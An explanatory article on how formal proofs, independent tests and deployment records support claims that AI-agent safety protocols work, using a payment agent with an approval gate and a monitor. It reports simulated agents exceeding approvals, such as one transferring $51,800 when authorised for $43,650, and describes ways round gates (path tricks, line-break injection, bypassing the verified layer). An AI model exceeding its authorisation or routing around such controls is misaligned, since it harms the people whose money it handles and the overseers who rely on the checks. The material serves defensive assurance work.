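# Deployment Records, Independent Testing and Formal Proof as Evidence That an AI Safety Protocol Works

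## What must be shown before a safety protocol counts as validated?

An AI safety protocol is a rule or mechanism meant to keep an AI system's actions within stated limits. It can be technical, such as a program that blocks certain commands, or organisational, such as a procedure that staff follow after an incident. Protocols matter more as companies move from chatbots, which write text for a person to read, to AI agents, which use software tools and act over many steps with little supervision. An agent that can send money or delete records can do harm before anyone looks at its output. Developers, regulators and customers therefore want evidence that a protocol works, which comes from mathematical proof, outside tests and records of live operation.

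The value of deployment records, independent testing and formal proof as evidence depends on the claim they are meant to support. "The protocol works" can mean several things, and good evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

### A payment agent, a gate and a monitor

A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them with orders and sends payment requests to the bank. An approval gate, which is an ordinary program, blocks any payment above $10,000 unless a human has signed for it. A monitor, which is a machine-learning model, reads every request and flags suspicious ones for staff to examine.

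The set-up resembles existing designs. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, works through the case of a purchasing agent that needs human approval above €5,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a payment design in which an agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice alone but needs two approvers for a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. In a simpler version for consumers, the British bank Starling's assistant prepares a payment and the customer authorises it with a tap, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant* (2026).

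If the company announces that its protocol works, it could mean any of these:

1. The gate never releases a large payment without a matching approval.
2. The monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests.
3. Losses are lower with the protocol than they would be without it.
4. Claims 1 to 3 will still hold after the model, the users or the attackers change.

Claim 1 is a "never" claim, so a single counterexample refutes it. People in the industry already make such claims. JP Morgan and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card are testing payment agents with fixed spending limits. CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*, which relays a CNBC report, quotes a JP Morgan executive as saying, "The agent will never be able to do anything out of the box." The trial behind that remark involved one simulated currency exchange, which is far too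 little evidence to support a "never" claim.

Much also depends on what counts as "matching". *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four AI models in simulated banks where the agent had to obtain approval through a queue, and check that it had been given, before carrying out certain transactions. Among the attempts in which the agent carried out the transaction, Gemini 4 Argon broke the approval rules in 17 of 64, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In one attempt, Gemini read its request for a larger amount as still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, although it was authorized to transfer only $43,650. A gate that checked only whether some approval was on file would have allowed that payment. In five of its violations, Sol paid $20.47 less than the approver had allowed. Few people would call that dangerous, but the company has to decide whether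 such a payment matches the approval.

*Provable Authority* requires the approver to sign a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the exact transaction, so a payment has no valid approval if its amount or payee is changed. Under this rule, claim 1 in the running example is that for every payment above $10,000 that the gate releases, an authorised person has signed an approval with the same payee and amount, and no earlier payment has used that approval.

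### Misses, false alarms and the mix of requests

Claim 2 is about a rate, and it tolerates some failures. A false negative is a harmful action that the protocol lets through. A false positive is a harmless action that it blocks or flags. The claim limits only false negatives, so a useless monitor that flagged every request would satisfy it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, describes the same trade-off in payment policies, where permissive ones allow large unauthorised transactions and restrictive ones get in the way of legitimate work. Koch would measure both kinds of error, along with delay and the extra load on human reviewers, and warns that staff will bypass a control that makes the system unusable.

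Suppose the agent sends a million requests a year and 100 of them are harmful. If the monitor flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, staff will face about 10,000 false alarms a year, or roughly 100 for every harmful request. The company would also need a century to see 10,000 harmful requests.

A miss rate also depends on what arrives. The mix of situations that a system meets in use, with their frequencies, is its operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out how the profile enters the calculation. Call each occasion on which the system has to do its job a demand. Let P(x) be the probability that the next demand is x, and let O(x) be 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 if it does not. Then

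probability of failure on a demand = Σ P(x) · O(x),

where the sum runs over all possible demands. For broad groups of requests, the miss rate in each group can take the place of O(x).

Suppose the payment agent's monitor misses 1 in 100,000 crude forgeries, but 1 in 500 genuine-looking invoices on which a thief has altered the bank details. If forgeries make up 99 per cent of the harmful requests and altered invoices the rest, the overall miss rate is about 0.3 in 10,000 and claim 2 holds. If thieves shift their efforts and forgeries fall to 90 per cent, the rate rises to about 2 in 10,000 and claim 2 becomes false, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

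For the same reason, the number of faults that engineers have found and removed is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent fewer failures (0.02 a year) than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years (0.2 a year).

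An AI agent may not have a usable profile. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that the profile is open-ended, because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers didn't list. Zhao thinks the old concepts still apply but the modelling gets much harder. A payment agent is one of the easier cases, since the company can log and count a year of ordinary invoices. Harmful requests are the difficult part, because thieves choose them and can change what they ask for.

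### Verification and validation

Verifying a protocol means checking that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must always or never do, while validating it means checking that it does what its users need in the setting where they use it. Engineers have long made this distinction. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes verification as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as a demonstration that it achieves its purpose in the intended environment. Both can use the same methods, including tests, analysis and inspection. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US standards institute for a standard on evaluating AI, builds on definitions from ISO 9000, the international quality-management standard, and adds that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and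 the organisation's own requirements.

In the running example, the gate can meet its specification and still fail to prevent theft. Suppose a thief gains control of the agent and splits a $36,000 payment into four payments of $9,000. The gate handles each payment as specified, but the company still loses the money because the designers limited single payments when it needed a limit on totals. Checking the gate against that specification would not uncover the mistake.

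Honest errors can also get past the gate. In one Bank-World task, all four models charged a simulated customer twice for the same fees, and in 23 attempts this left the customer $344.20 short. A gate for large payments would not prevent that loss, so a perfect record on claim 1 would not establish claim 3. Blocking bad actions does not guarantee good results either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights an experiment in which a checker intercepted most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

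These terms are often used more loosely than the definitions suggest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent's controls as "validated against its specifications", which NASA would call verification. NIST's August 2026 notice for *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was still inviting comments on how to define the terms. Under the stricter definitions, a company that has established only claim 1 has a verified gate. To call the whole protocol validated, it also needs support for claims 2 and 3 under its own conditions of use, and for claim 4 for as long as it wants to rely on the result.

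### What proof, testing and records contribute

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a mathematical description of a system meets its specification in every case the description covers. It addresses claim 1 most directly, because the gate is ordinary software with a clear rule. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes this approach for the layer of software between an AI and the outside world. The proof covers every action the AI could emit in the layer's fixed format, whatever the AI's training or strategy. The monitor is harder to verify. NIST's outline states that formal verification of large AI models is "not generally achievable", and *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) notes that existing proofs about neural networks concern the robustness of individual networks, not rules of conduct such as a lending limit. Even for the gate, a proof depends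 on assumptions, such as that every payment passes through it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) accordingly limits the method to well-specified components under explicit assumptions. The specification may also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that translations of plain-language rules into formal ones usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning, and a proof built on a mistranslated rule gives false assurance.

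In independent testing, a party other than the developer or operator designs or runs the tests. NIST, for example, offers to test AI models as a neutral third party, using data it has not released so that developers cannot have trained on them. Its initial tasks are in image analysis, not payments. Testing addresses claim 2 most directly, because a tester can write thousands of requests known to be harmful and count how many the monitor misses. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which seeks out hard cases to find faults, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in use. Testers often do the former, and the miss rate they find is not the miss rate in operation unless they reweight the results to fit the operational profile. No set of tests can cover everything an agent might meet.

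A deployment record is a log, an incident report or a sampled transcript from a system in real use. It becomes field evidence once someone has labelled and analysed it to support or refute a claim. Good records need planning. *Policy Cards* (2025), for example, ties each rule for a bank's payment agent to items that the system must record, such as a risk score and the status of identity checks. Because deployment records come from real requests, staff and thieves, they address claim 3 most directly and are the natural source for the operational profile. Their weakness is that they include only the errors somebody noticed. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), the head of the brokerage Charles Schwab said that his firm blocks unauthorised agents trying to move client money 10 to 20 times a week. Calculating a miss rate would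 also require the number of agents that got through, and calculating the losses avoided would require an estimate of what the blocked agents would have done. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses incident reports to classify causes, but declines to calculate rates from them when nobody has recorded how much the system was in use.

Claim 4 is about the future, but all the evidence for it comes from the past. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the model or its tools change, and the company may not control when that happens. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on models that outside providers can update without notice. A proof about the gate still holds with a new model if the gate and the proof's other assumptions stay the same, because it does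 not depend on which model sends the requests. The monitor's miss rate can change with a new model or a new kind of fraud, so either is a reason to measure it again.

### Claims about people

A gate that requires a signature depends on the judgement of the person signing. The protocols, together with the people and duties by which an organisation decides what its AI may do and responds to failures, form a governance system. To claim that this system works is also to claim that approvers read what they sign, that staff examine flagged requests in time, and that employees who leave lose their signing keys.

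The claim that approvers read each request is the hardest to establish. A valid signature shows that someone used the right key, and a tap on a phone shows that someone touched the screen, but neither shows that the person compared the payee with the invoice. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, among the human conditions that affect AI failures. The monitor could make this worse, because someone who has cleared 99 false alarms in a row may approve the next request out of habit. The company could test the claim by slipping requests with a wrong payee into the queue, under safeguards that stop the money from leaving, and counting how many of those requests approvers sign.

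*The Gold in Bias* (2026) proposes a similar division of evidence for assurance, with one ladder for internal validity, which includes formal proof, and another for external validity, which includes evaluation under realistic conditions of use. A protocol can therefore have strong evidence of one kind and weak evidence of the other. The table lists what one would expect each kind of evidence to contribute to the company's claims, though the evidence may overturn these expectations.

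| Claim | Formal proof | Independent testing | Deployment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The gate never releases a large payment without a matching approval | Strong, if every payment passes through the gate | Can find a counterexample but cannot rule one out | Can reveal payments that went around the gate |
| 2. The monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests | Little or none | Main source, if the test requests resemble real ones | Weak alone: harmful requests are rare and misses go unnoticed |
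| 3. Losses are lower with the protocol | None | Some, from simulated comparisons | Main source, given a fair comparison |
| 4. Claims 1 to 3 survive change | Strong for an unchanged gate, none for the rest | Useful if testers repeat it after each change | Early warning of trouble; uncertain guide to new conditions |
| Approvers read what they sign | None | Some, from planted errors | Some, from signing times and mistakes that surface later |

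## What does a formal proof of a safety protocol establish?

A formal proof of claim 1, that the gate never releases a large payment without a matching approval, is about a mathematical description of the gate, called a model. The gate is simple enough for the whole proof to fit here.

### A proof for a small gate

To keep the model small, suppose that every payment needs an approval, whatever its size. The model has three records:

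- **P** holds the current amount and payee for each payment number.
- **A** holds the approvals. Each approval names a payment number, an amount and a payee.
- **S** holds the payments that the gate has sent, with the number, amount and payee of each.

All three records start empty, and only four steps can change them.

| Step | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The payment number is new | P gains the number, amount and payee |
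| Approve | An authorised person signs a number, an amount and a payee | A gains that approval |
| Edit | The gate has not yet sent the payment | The amount or payee in P changes |
| Send | The gate has not sent this number before, and A has an approval with the same number, current amount and current payee | S gains the number, amount and payee |

The agent can request payments, edit them and submit them to the gate for sending, in any order and any number of times, but it cannot approve them.

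The property to prove is that anything sent was approved for that amount and recipient. In symbols, this is S ⊆ A, meaning every entry in S is also in A. A property that holds at the start and after every permitted step is called an invariant, and it is usually proved by induction.

At the start S is empty, so it contains no unapproved payment. Suppose the property holds at some moment. Request and Edit change only P, so they cannot affect it. Approve adds an entry to A, which cannot remove an approval that a sent payment relies on. Send adds an entry to S, but only if the same entry is already in A. Since the property holds at the start and no step can break it, it holds after any number of steps. The argument doesn't depend on the number of payments or the agent's reasons for requesting them, so it holds even if a hijacked agent requests a million payments.

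Claim 1 also requires that no two payments use the same approval. This holds because the gate sends each payment number once and every approval names a single number. To restore the $10,000 threshold, the designers would apply the approval check and the property only to payments above $10,000. The proof would otherwise stay the same.

A proof can fail even though the gate is safe. Suppose the company adds a step that lets a manager withdraw an approval. If the manager does so after the gate has sent the payment, S contains an entry with no matching entry in A, so the invariant is false even though nothing went wrong with the payment. The designers should instead require that the approval existed when the gate sent the money. Trying to write the proof makes them settle questions like this early.

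### An approval that names only the payment number

Now suppose that an approval names only the payment number. Before sending payment 1, the gate checks that someone has approved payment 1, but not for how much or to whom. The induction fails at Send, because the approval no longer guarantees anything about the current amount. A model checker, which is a program that explores the steps a model allows, would return a sequence like this one:

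| Step | Payment 1 in P | Approval in A | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests $100 for a supplier | $100 | None | Nothing |
| A manager approves payment 1 | $100 | Payment 1 | Nothing |
| The agent edits the amount to $10,000 | $10,000 | Payment 1 | Nothing |
| The gate sends payment 1 | $10,000 | Payment 1 | $10,000 |

Every step followed the rules, but the manager approved $100 and the supplier received $10,000. The designers could go back to approvals that name the amount and payee, or make every edit cancel the approval.

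Article 5 of EU Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the code that authorises a payment to be specific to the amount and payee the payer agreed to. According to the European Banking Authority, the underlying directive requires this link for remote electronic payments.

Some agent software restricts the approval further. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that checks every tool call against a written policy. The gate is written in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. The agent can use each approval only once, for one action with its exact arguments. The approval is also tied to the details shown to the user and the state of the relevant records at the time. If those records change after the user agrees, the approval is no longer valid.

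Missing links between approval and payment also occur in protocols that companies use or plan to use. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models four protocols through which AI agents can buy things and examines 86 cases. Of these, 46 were already known or were used to calibrate the method, and 40 were inconsistencies that nobody had documented. In one, software could accept an approval without checking that it belonged to the final checkout. In another, a request could be counted twice if the reply was lost and the request was retried. Jiang and colleagues reproduced some of the problems in working code, but they caution that the 40 inconsistencies are not demonstrated weaknesses in live payment systems.

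### Model checking, deductive proof and refinement

A model checker searches from the initial state by applying every permitted step, then does the same to each resulting state until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. If it explores shorter sequences of steps before longer ones, the first violation it finds is one of the shortest, which makes the fault easier to understand.

The main difficulty is the number of states. With two possible amounts and two possible payees, a single payment in the small model has up to 400 combinations of entries in P, A and S. Three payments have up to 64 million. With no limit on the number of payments, the search would never end, so engineers shrink the model or stop the search after a fixed number of steps. A search that finds no violation in 20 steps rules out violations only within those 20 steps.

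Deductive proof covers all the states with one argument, as the induction did. A person or an AI system writes the argument and a program checks it. The hard part is often finding a property strong enough for the induction to work. Suppose the gate flags a payment when a matching approval arrives, removes the flag after any edit, and checks only the flag before sending. This gate is safe, but S ⊆ A is no longer enough for the induction, because that property doesn't connect the flag with an approval. The designers have to add the property that every flagged payment has an approval for its current amount and payee, and prove both properties together.

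Many tools combine search with deduction. An SMT solver, for instance, searches for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. Engineers can use it to look for a state in which the invariant holds but one permitted step breaks it. If the solver shows that no such state exists, it has proved the induction step. Jiang and colleagues used Tamarin, a security-protocol prover that can handle any number of simultaneous sessions. Its search isn't guaranteed to finish, so they reported only the checks that finished.

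Model checking and deductive proof both produce results about a model, but the company runs a program. To connect the program to the model, engineers use refinement. They match each program state to a model state, then show that whatever the program does corresponds to steps the model allows. In the small model, Send is a single step, but a real program has to read the amount, look up the approval and instruct the bank. If the agent can change the amount between the look-up and the instruction, the program can do something the model doesn't allow, and the refinement proof fails. Locking the payment record during all three operations would fix this.

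*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example of the gap. An agent requests a $200 hotel payment, no reply arrives, and the business pauses the agent. The payment may still go through minutes later, or it may already have gone through and only the reply was lost. *TrustBound* proves in Lean that a payment service can account for every payment if it follows three rules. It must record each payment in a journal before authorizing it, be able to stop new entries, and then establish what happened to each recorded payment. The central invariant, which resembles the small gate's, is that every payment that has happened or could still happen appears in the journal.

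They also removed eight of the proof's premises one at a time, and Lean rejected the altered proof each time, so the proof needs all eight. However, the working service is a Python program that they didn't prove correct. They recorded it in six scenarios and used Lean to confirm that all 64 recorded steps fitted the model, which is evidence only about those six runs. When they ran several workers at once, they found a conflict caused by reading the provider's information out of order. Making each reading and its journal update a single operation removed the conflict in every case they tested.

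### A theorem that covers any AI

The small proof used no facts about the agent. In *Containment Verification*, Royce Moon and Lav Varshney turn this into a general theorem about agent frameworks, the software that carries out an AI's actions. They represent the AI as a procedure that can return any action of a given type, such as "read this file" or "call this tool".

The theorem concerns two models of the framework. The abstract model M describes safe behaviour, and the more detailed model I describes how the framework operates. In both models, an action *a* takes the system from state *s* to state *s′* and produces an event *e*, such as a file read. If the framework rejects the action, the event has no outside effect. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is true if the step is acceptable. M and I each have their own version, Π_M and Π_I.

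The theorem has two premises:

1. **Abstract safety.** For every possible sequence of actions, each step of M satisfies Π_M.
2. **Refinement.** I and M start in matching states. Whenever I takes a step, M can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state. If M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

Every step of I therefore satisfies Π_I, whichever AI chooses the actions. Each step in any run of I has a matching step of M by refinement, so M has a parallel run with the same actions. Every step in that parallel run satisfies Π_M by abstract safety, so every step in the run of I satisfies Π_I by the last part of the refinement premise.

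For the payment gate, M could be the four-step model above, and I could be a detailed description of the gate's program. The event would be the instruction to the bank, and the policy would permit it only if the state contained a matching approval.

To conclude anything about actual money, the company also has to assume that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified gate. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. If the agent also had a password for the bank's website, it could make a payment there without producing any event in the model, and the theorem would still be true.

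The gate's own records cannot show that the assumption holds. Nandi and colleagues constructed pairs of payment histories with identical visible records, in which one history also contained a payment that bypassed the service. No rule based only on those records can distinguish the two histories. To rule out such payments, the company would have to control every password, connection and employee account that can start a payment, including those it uses to recover from a breakdown.

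The theorem also covers only properties of actions, events and system states, so it cannot establish that an email the agent writes is truthful. Its guarantee is weaker when the permitted actions are broad. If one of them is "run any command", the agent may be able to do almost anything without violating the policy.

### A proof with nothing to check

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small open-source agent framework, which they modelled with four types of action. Their policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

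These rules are modest. The tool rule restricts only which tools the agent calls, so an agent with a payment tool on its list could still pay any amount. The file rule requires each file's path to start with the path of the workspace. If the workspace is /work, the path /work/../payroll satisfies the rule but, on many systems, leads to a folder outside the workspace. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the agent could read the payroll even though the proof holds.

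AI models wrote the specifications and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. An AI that has seen the program might write a specification that merely restates what the program does. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the program from the AI while it wrote the safety property, and compared the results with runs in which it could see everything. They also put every specification through three checks:

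1. **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to read the specification, with all its types consistent, within 30 seconds.
2. **Vacuity.** The pipeline strips the supporting invariant down to almost nothing and empties the proofs. Dafny must then reject the result. If it doesn't, the specification demands too little.
3. **Discrimination.** An AI inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny must reject that as well.

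The four runs used two example agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every specification passed all three checks, and Dafny verified every final proof. Checking the finished proofs took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the agent's workflow, but writing and repairing them took between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, or word fragments, of AI processing per run. Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks, with dozens of action types, to future work.

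One of the verified specifications had a safety condition that was trivially true. The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list. The specification template had no record of documents, only a record of tool calls and a list of approved tools. When the AI could not see the program, it used the tool record to stand for the documents, so the proof covered them. When it could see the program, it did not treat documents as tools and left the tool record empty. The condition "every tool called is on the approved list" was then true because the record contained no tool calls, and the specification did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

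Moon and Varshney report that this specification passed all three checks. The checks tested the invariant that supports the proof, but not whether each safety condition had anything to apply to. The payment gate could have the same fault. If the designers forgot to make Send add an entry to S, S would always be empty, so S ⊆ A would always hold and the proof would succeed.

As a remedy, Moon and Varshney propose confirming that each condition applies to something in at least one state the model can reach. Jiang and colleagues already do something similar. Before interpreting a proof about a payment, they show that the model can complete that kind of payment, and 269 of their 529 formal statements assert that a particular sequence is possible. The payment company would need to show that just one such sequence is possible, in which a manager approves a payment and the gate sends it.

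### What the proof takes for granted

Everything that has to be right for a proof to apply, but that the proof doesn't establish, is its trusted base. Moon and Varshney list theirs openly. Translated to the payment gate, it contains:

- the policy itself, including the decision about what counts as a matching approval;
- the definitions that match states and events in the detailed model with those in the abstract model;
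- effect exclusivity;
- the code that turns the AI's raw output into a typed action and passes it to the gate;
- Dafny's proof checker, and its compiler, which translates the verified code into Python.

The proof does not depend on the AI model, its training or its prompts, which is the main attraction of the method. But it does not cover timing, hardware faults or simultaneous operations. Leaving out simultaneous operations is a serious omission for a payment gate, because an edit could occur between the approval check and the instruction to the bank. Moon and Varshney ran the compiled program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones. This test is useful, but it covers only the sequences they tried.

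The approvals can be another weak point. The theorem of Sankar and colleagues guarantees that an unused approval for the action exists when the policy requires one, but not that anybody gave it. In their customer-service experiments, a separate AI model stood in for the confirmation screen, and an audit found that it had produced some incorrect confirmations, which even a gate that works perfectly will accept.

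Those experiments also show how much a formal policy can leave out. Sankar and colleagues ran five AI models on simulated customer-service tasks. The models carried out at least 33 actions that the formal policy forbade when there was no gate, and none when there was one. Since the theorem already implies this second result, it mainly confirms that the surrounding software worked. An AI judge that assessed the same tasks against the full written policy flagged 9.7 per cent of them without the gate and still flagged 6.5 per cent with it. Some of those flags were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that nobody had translated into the formal policy.

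The proof also does not establish how much useful work a gate prevents, and this differed widely between two gates that both satisfied the theorem. In the customer-service tasks, the completion rate fell only slightly, from 72.7 per cent without a gate to 70.9 per cent with one that also explained its refusals. In a second set of experiments, which tested resistance to attacks, the gate let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

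### Verification compared with tests, AI judges and physicians

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a June preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares formal verification with other ways of finding faults in medical decision rules. The comparison used 832 small rule systems, 612 of which violated a stated safety property. In one, a rule blocked a dangerous drug for patients on blood thinners, but a higher-priority rule allowed it again. Others dropped a patient's unmet need from the record after several visits, although nobody had dealt with it.

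| Method | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification with an SMT solver | 612 of 612 | 0 of 220 |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 612 of 612 | 0 of 220 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as a judge | 602 of 612 | 11 of 220 |
| 1,000 random tests of each rule system | 569 of 612 | 0 of 220 |
| Three physicians, by majority vote | 16 of 20 | 1 of 10 |

The physicians saw only 30 of the rule systems. On those 30, verification and GPT-5.5 each found all 20 violations, and random testing found 18.

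The perfect score for verification mainly shows that the researchers translated their rules into the solver's language correctly. They made the rule systems themselves, their programs generated the 612 violations, and a physician on the team wrote the safety properties. Every variable was a yes-or-no value, a choice from a short list or a whole number within a fixed range, and SMT solvers handle such problems well. The systems were also small enough that the researchers could obtain the correct answers without a solver, by trying every input or exploring every state the rules could reach. That exhaustive search would itself have scored 612 out of 612. Verification is more useful when a system has too many cases to try one by one.

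The comparison also leaves out errors in the properties themselves, because every planted fault violated a property that the researchers treated as correct. The preprint acknowledges that real medical rules often have exceptions and that errors in the specification remain the main risk. Physicians might be better at spotting a rule that makes no medical sense than at finding an unlucky combination of six conditions, but the study didn't test this.

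Random testing found every violation that depended on up to four conditions or visits, but missed 43 that depended on more. Random inputs rarely meet many conditions at once. If a violation occurs only when 12 independent yes-or-no conditions all have a particular value, a random input triggers it once in 4,096 tries on average, and 1,000 tests have only about a 22 per cent chance of finding it. A tester who deliberately combined conditions would probably have done better, and a thief looking for a way past the payment gate would not choose inputs at random.

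The researchers also applied verification to three published medical guidelines written by other people. They encoded the rules of one guideline, on feverish infants, and proved that for all 1,696 combinations of age and test results, the rules would never send home a baby who met the criteria for staying in hospital. When they left out one blood-test criterion, the solver found a case in which the faulty rules would discharge a 22-day-old baby. This is closer to how a hospital might use the method, although the researchers again chose the error.

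The most awkward result for them was that verification tied with GPT-5.5, since they had predicted it would find more violations than the AI judges. They argue that the important difference is the kind of evidence each provides. The solver returns a proof covering every input, a counterexample that anyone can replay, or an undecided result. GPT-5.5 gives a verdict, and its 832 correct verdicts don't guarantee that the next one will be correct. The solver also took about 3 milliseconds per rule system, compared with 5.9 seconds for GPT-5.5.

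That argument is sound as long as the verifier works. During the study, a bug in the verifier made it report a property as proved when the solver had run out of time. The researchers caught the bug because they had an independent set of correct answers, which a company verifying its own payment gate would normally lack. The company could at least test its verifier on some gates with known faults, such as the one whose approvals include only the payment number, and confirm that it rejects them.

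## How can a proven protocol still fail in use?

A proven protocol can fail only when something in the proof's trusted base is wrong. The fault can lie in three places:

1. The specification omits something that matters.
2. The running system does something that the model doesn't allow.
3. The tools and machinery, such as the proof checker, the compiler or the hardware, are faulty.

The payment gate could fail because of an omission in its specification, even if its code were perfect. The company wanted managers to consider each payment before approving it, but the specification required only a signature. Suppose a thief alters the bank details on a $48,000 invoice. The agent copies the details into a payment request, and a manager with forty requests to clear signs it without opening the invoice. The gate finds a valid approval for the same payee and amount, so it sends the money to the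 thief. The invariant still holds, because someone approved every payment the gate sent.

The designers could tighten the specification so that the gate refuses a signature until the manager has opened the invoice or entered the last four digits of the account number. This would make careless signing harder but wouldn't guarantee that the manager reads carefully. A better rule might allow large payments only to accounts that staff have confirmed with the supplier by phone. The gate can enforce this rule exactly, and it would have stopped the theft if staff had made the call. The company would still depend on staff to be careful, but they could do the checking at a calmer time.

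### What testers found in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, which is hard to program correctly because servers crash and messages get lost.

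| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required a server to carry out each request only once |
| Shim layer, the code between the verified program and the network or disk | 11 | A server accepted duplicate messages, so old data could overwrite newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools reported success after the prover had crashed |

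Most of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment the code ran in. Verdi's shim layer used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks inside a request, so a client could insert extra commands. A payment gate that sent instructions to the bank as lines of text could have the same weakness, because a line break in an invoice reference might turn one approved payment into two. Verdi's shim layer also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

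One crash occurred in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. The proof didn't cover memory use, so the crash did not contradict it. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. A payment gate that crashed this way would release no payments, approved or unapproved.

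The specification bug in IronFleet is more worrying for a company that relies on a proof. IronFleet's program ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. If the payment gate's specification had the same gap, a programmer could remove the protection against paying twice and the proof would still succeed.

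The worst tool bug caused IronFleet's build program to accept any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. The build program stopped reading the verifier's report at the line that counted errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed because the developers had mistakenly packaged a 64-bit version of it with 32-bit libraries.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed other bugs. Still, they searched for more than eight months, looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols and found none. They also sampled 555 bugs reported over a year in four mature, unverified systems, and 12 were in the protocols. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the unverified systems had many more features and users, but the contrast fits the idea that the proofs prevented the errors they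 covered. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim-layer bugs.

The gap between model and program can be wider when engineers verify only a design and write the program separately. Raft, the method Verdi uses to keep servers in agreement, has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes faults in programs that implement it. Antithesis sells testing tools, so it has an interest in this finding, but it also argues that these programs would have had vastly more bugs without the specification.

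Even a verified program needs a compiler to turn it into instructions for a processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing this step for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If two versions of the same program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, and 25 of those in the widely used compiler GCC were serious enough to hold up a release.

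One of the 11 compilers, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof for most of its work. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its unverified front end that made it silently produce wrong code. One bug made it compare −1 with another number incorrectly, because it treated both as numbers that cannot be negative. A gate that compares a payment with a limit depends on this kind of comparison. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the maximum size of a number in one instruction. The next program in the chain caught that error. The team also found a handful of crashes.

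CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and the version then under development was the only compiler in which they could not find wrong-code errors. It had none of the bugs they found in the middle stages of every other compiler.

In both studies, almost all the bugs were outside what the proof covered, so the payment company would probably gain more from testing the code around its gate than from testing the gate again. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for such testing. It duplicates messages, interrupts writes to disk and deliberately makes verification fail to check that the tools report it. The toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

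### What a proof about a neural network says

The payment company's monitor is a neural network, and proofs about neural networks usually concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Take an image x\* that the network labels as a 7, and a number ε that limits how much each pixel may change. The verifier tries to prove that

for every image x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε, the network gives x the same label as x\*,

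where ‖x − x\*‖ is the largest change in any pixel.

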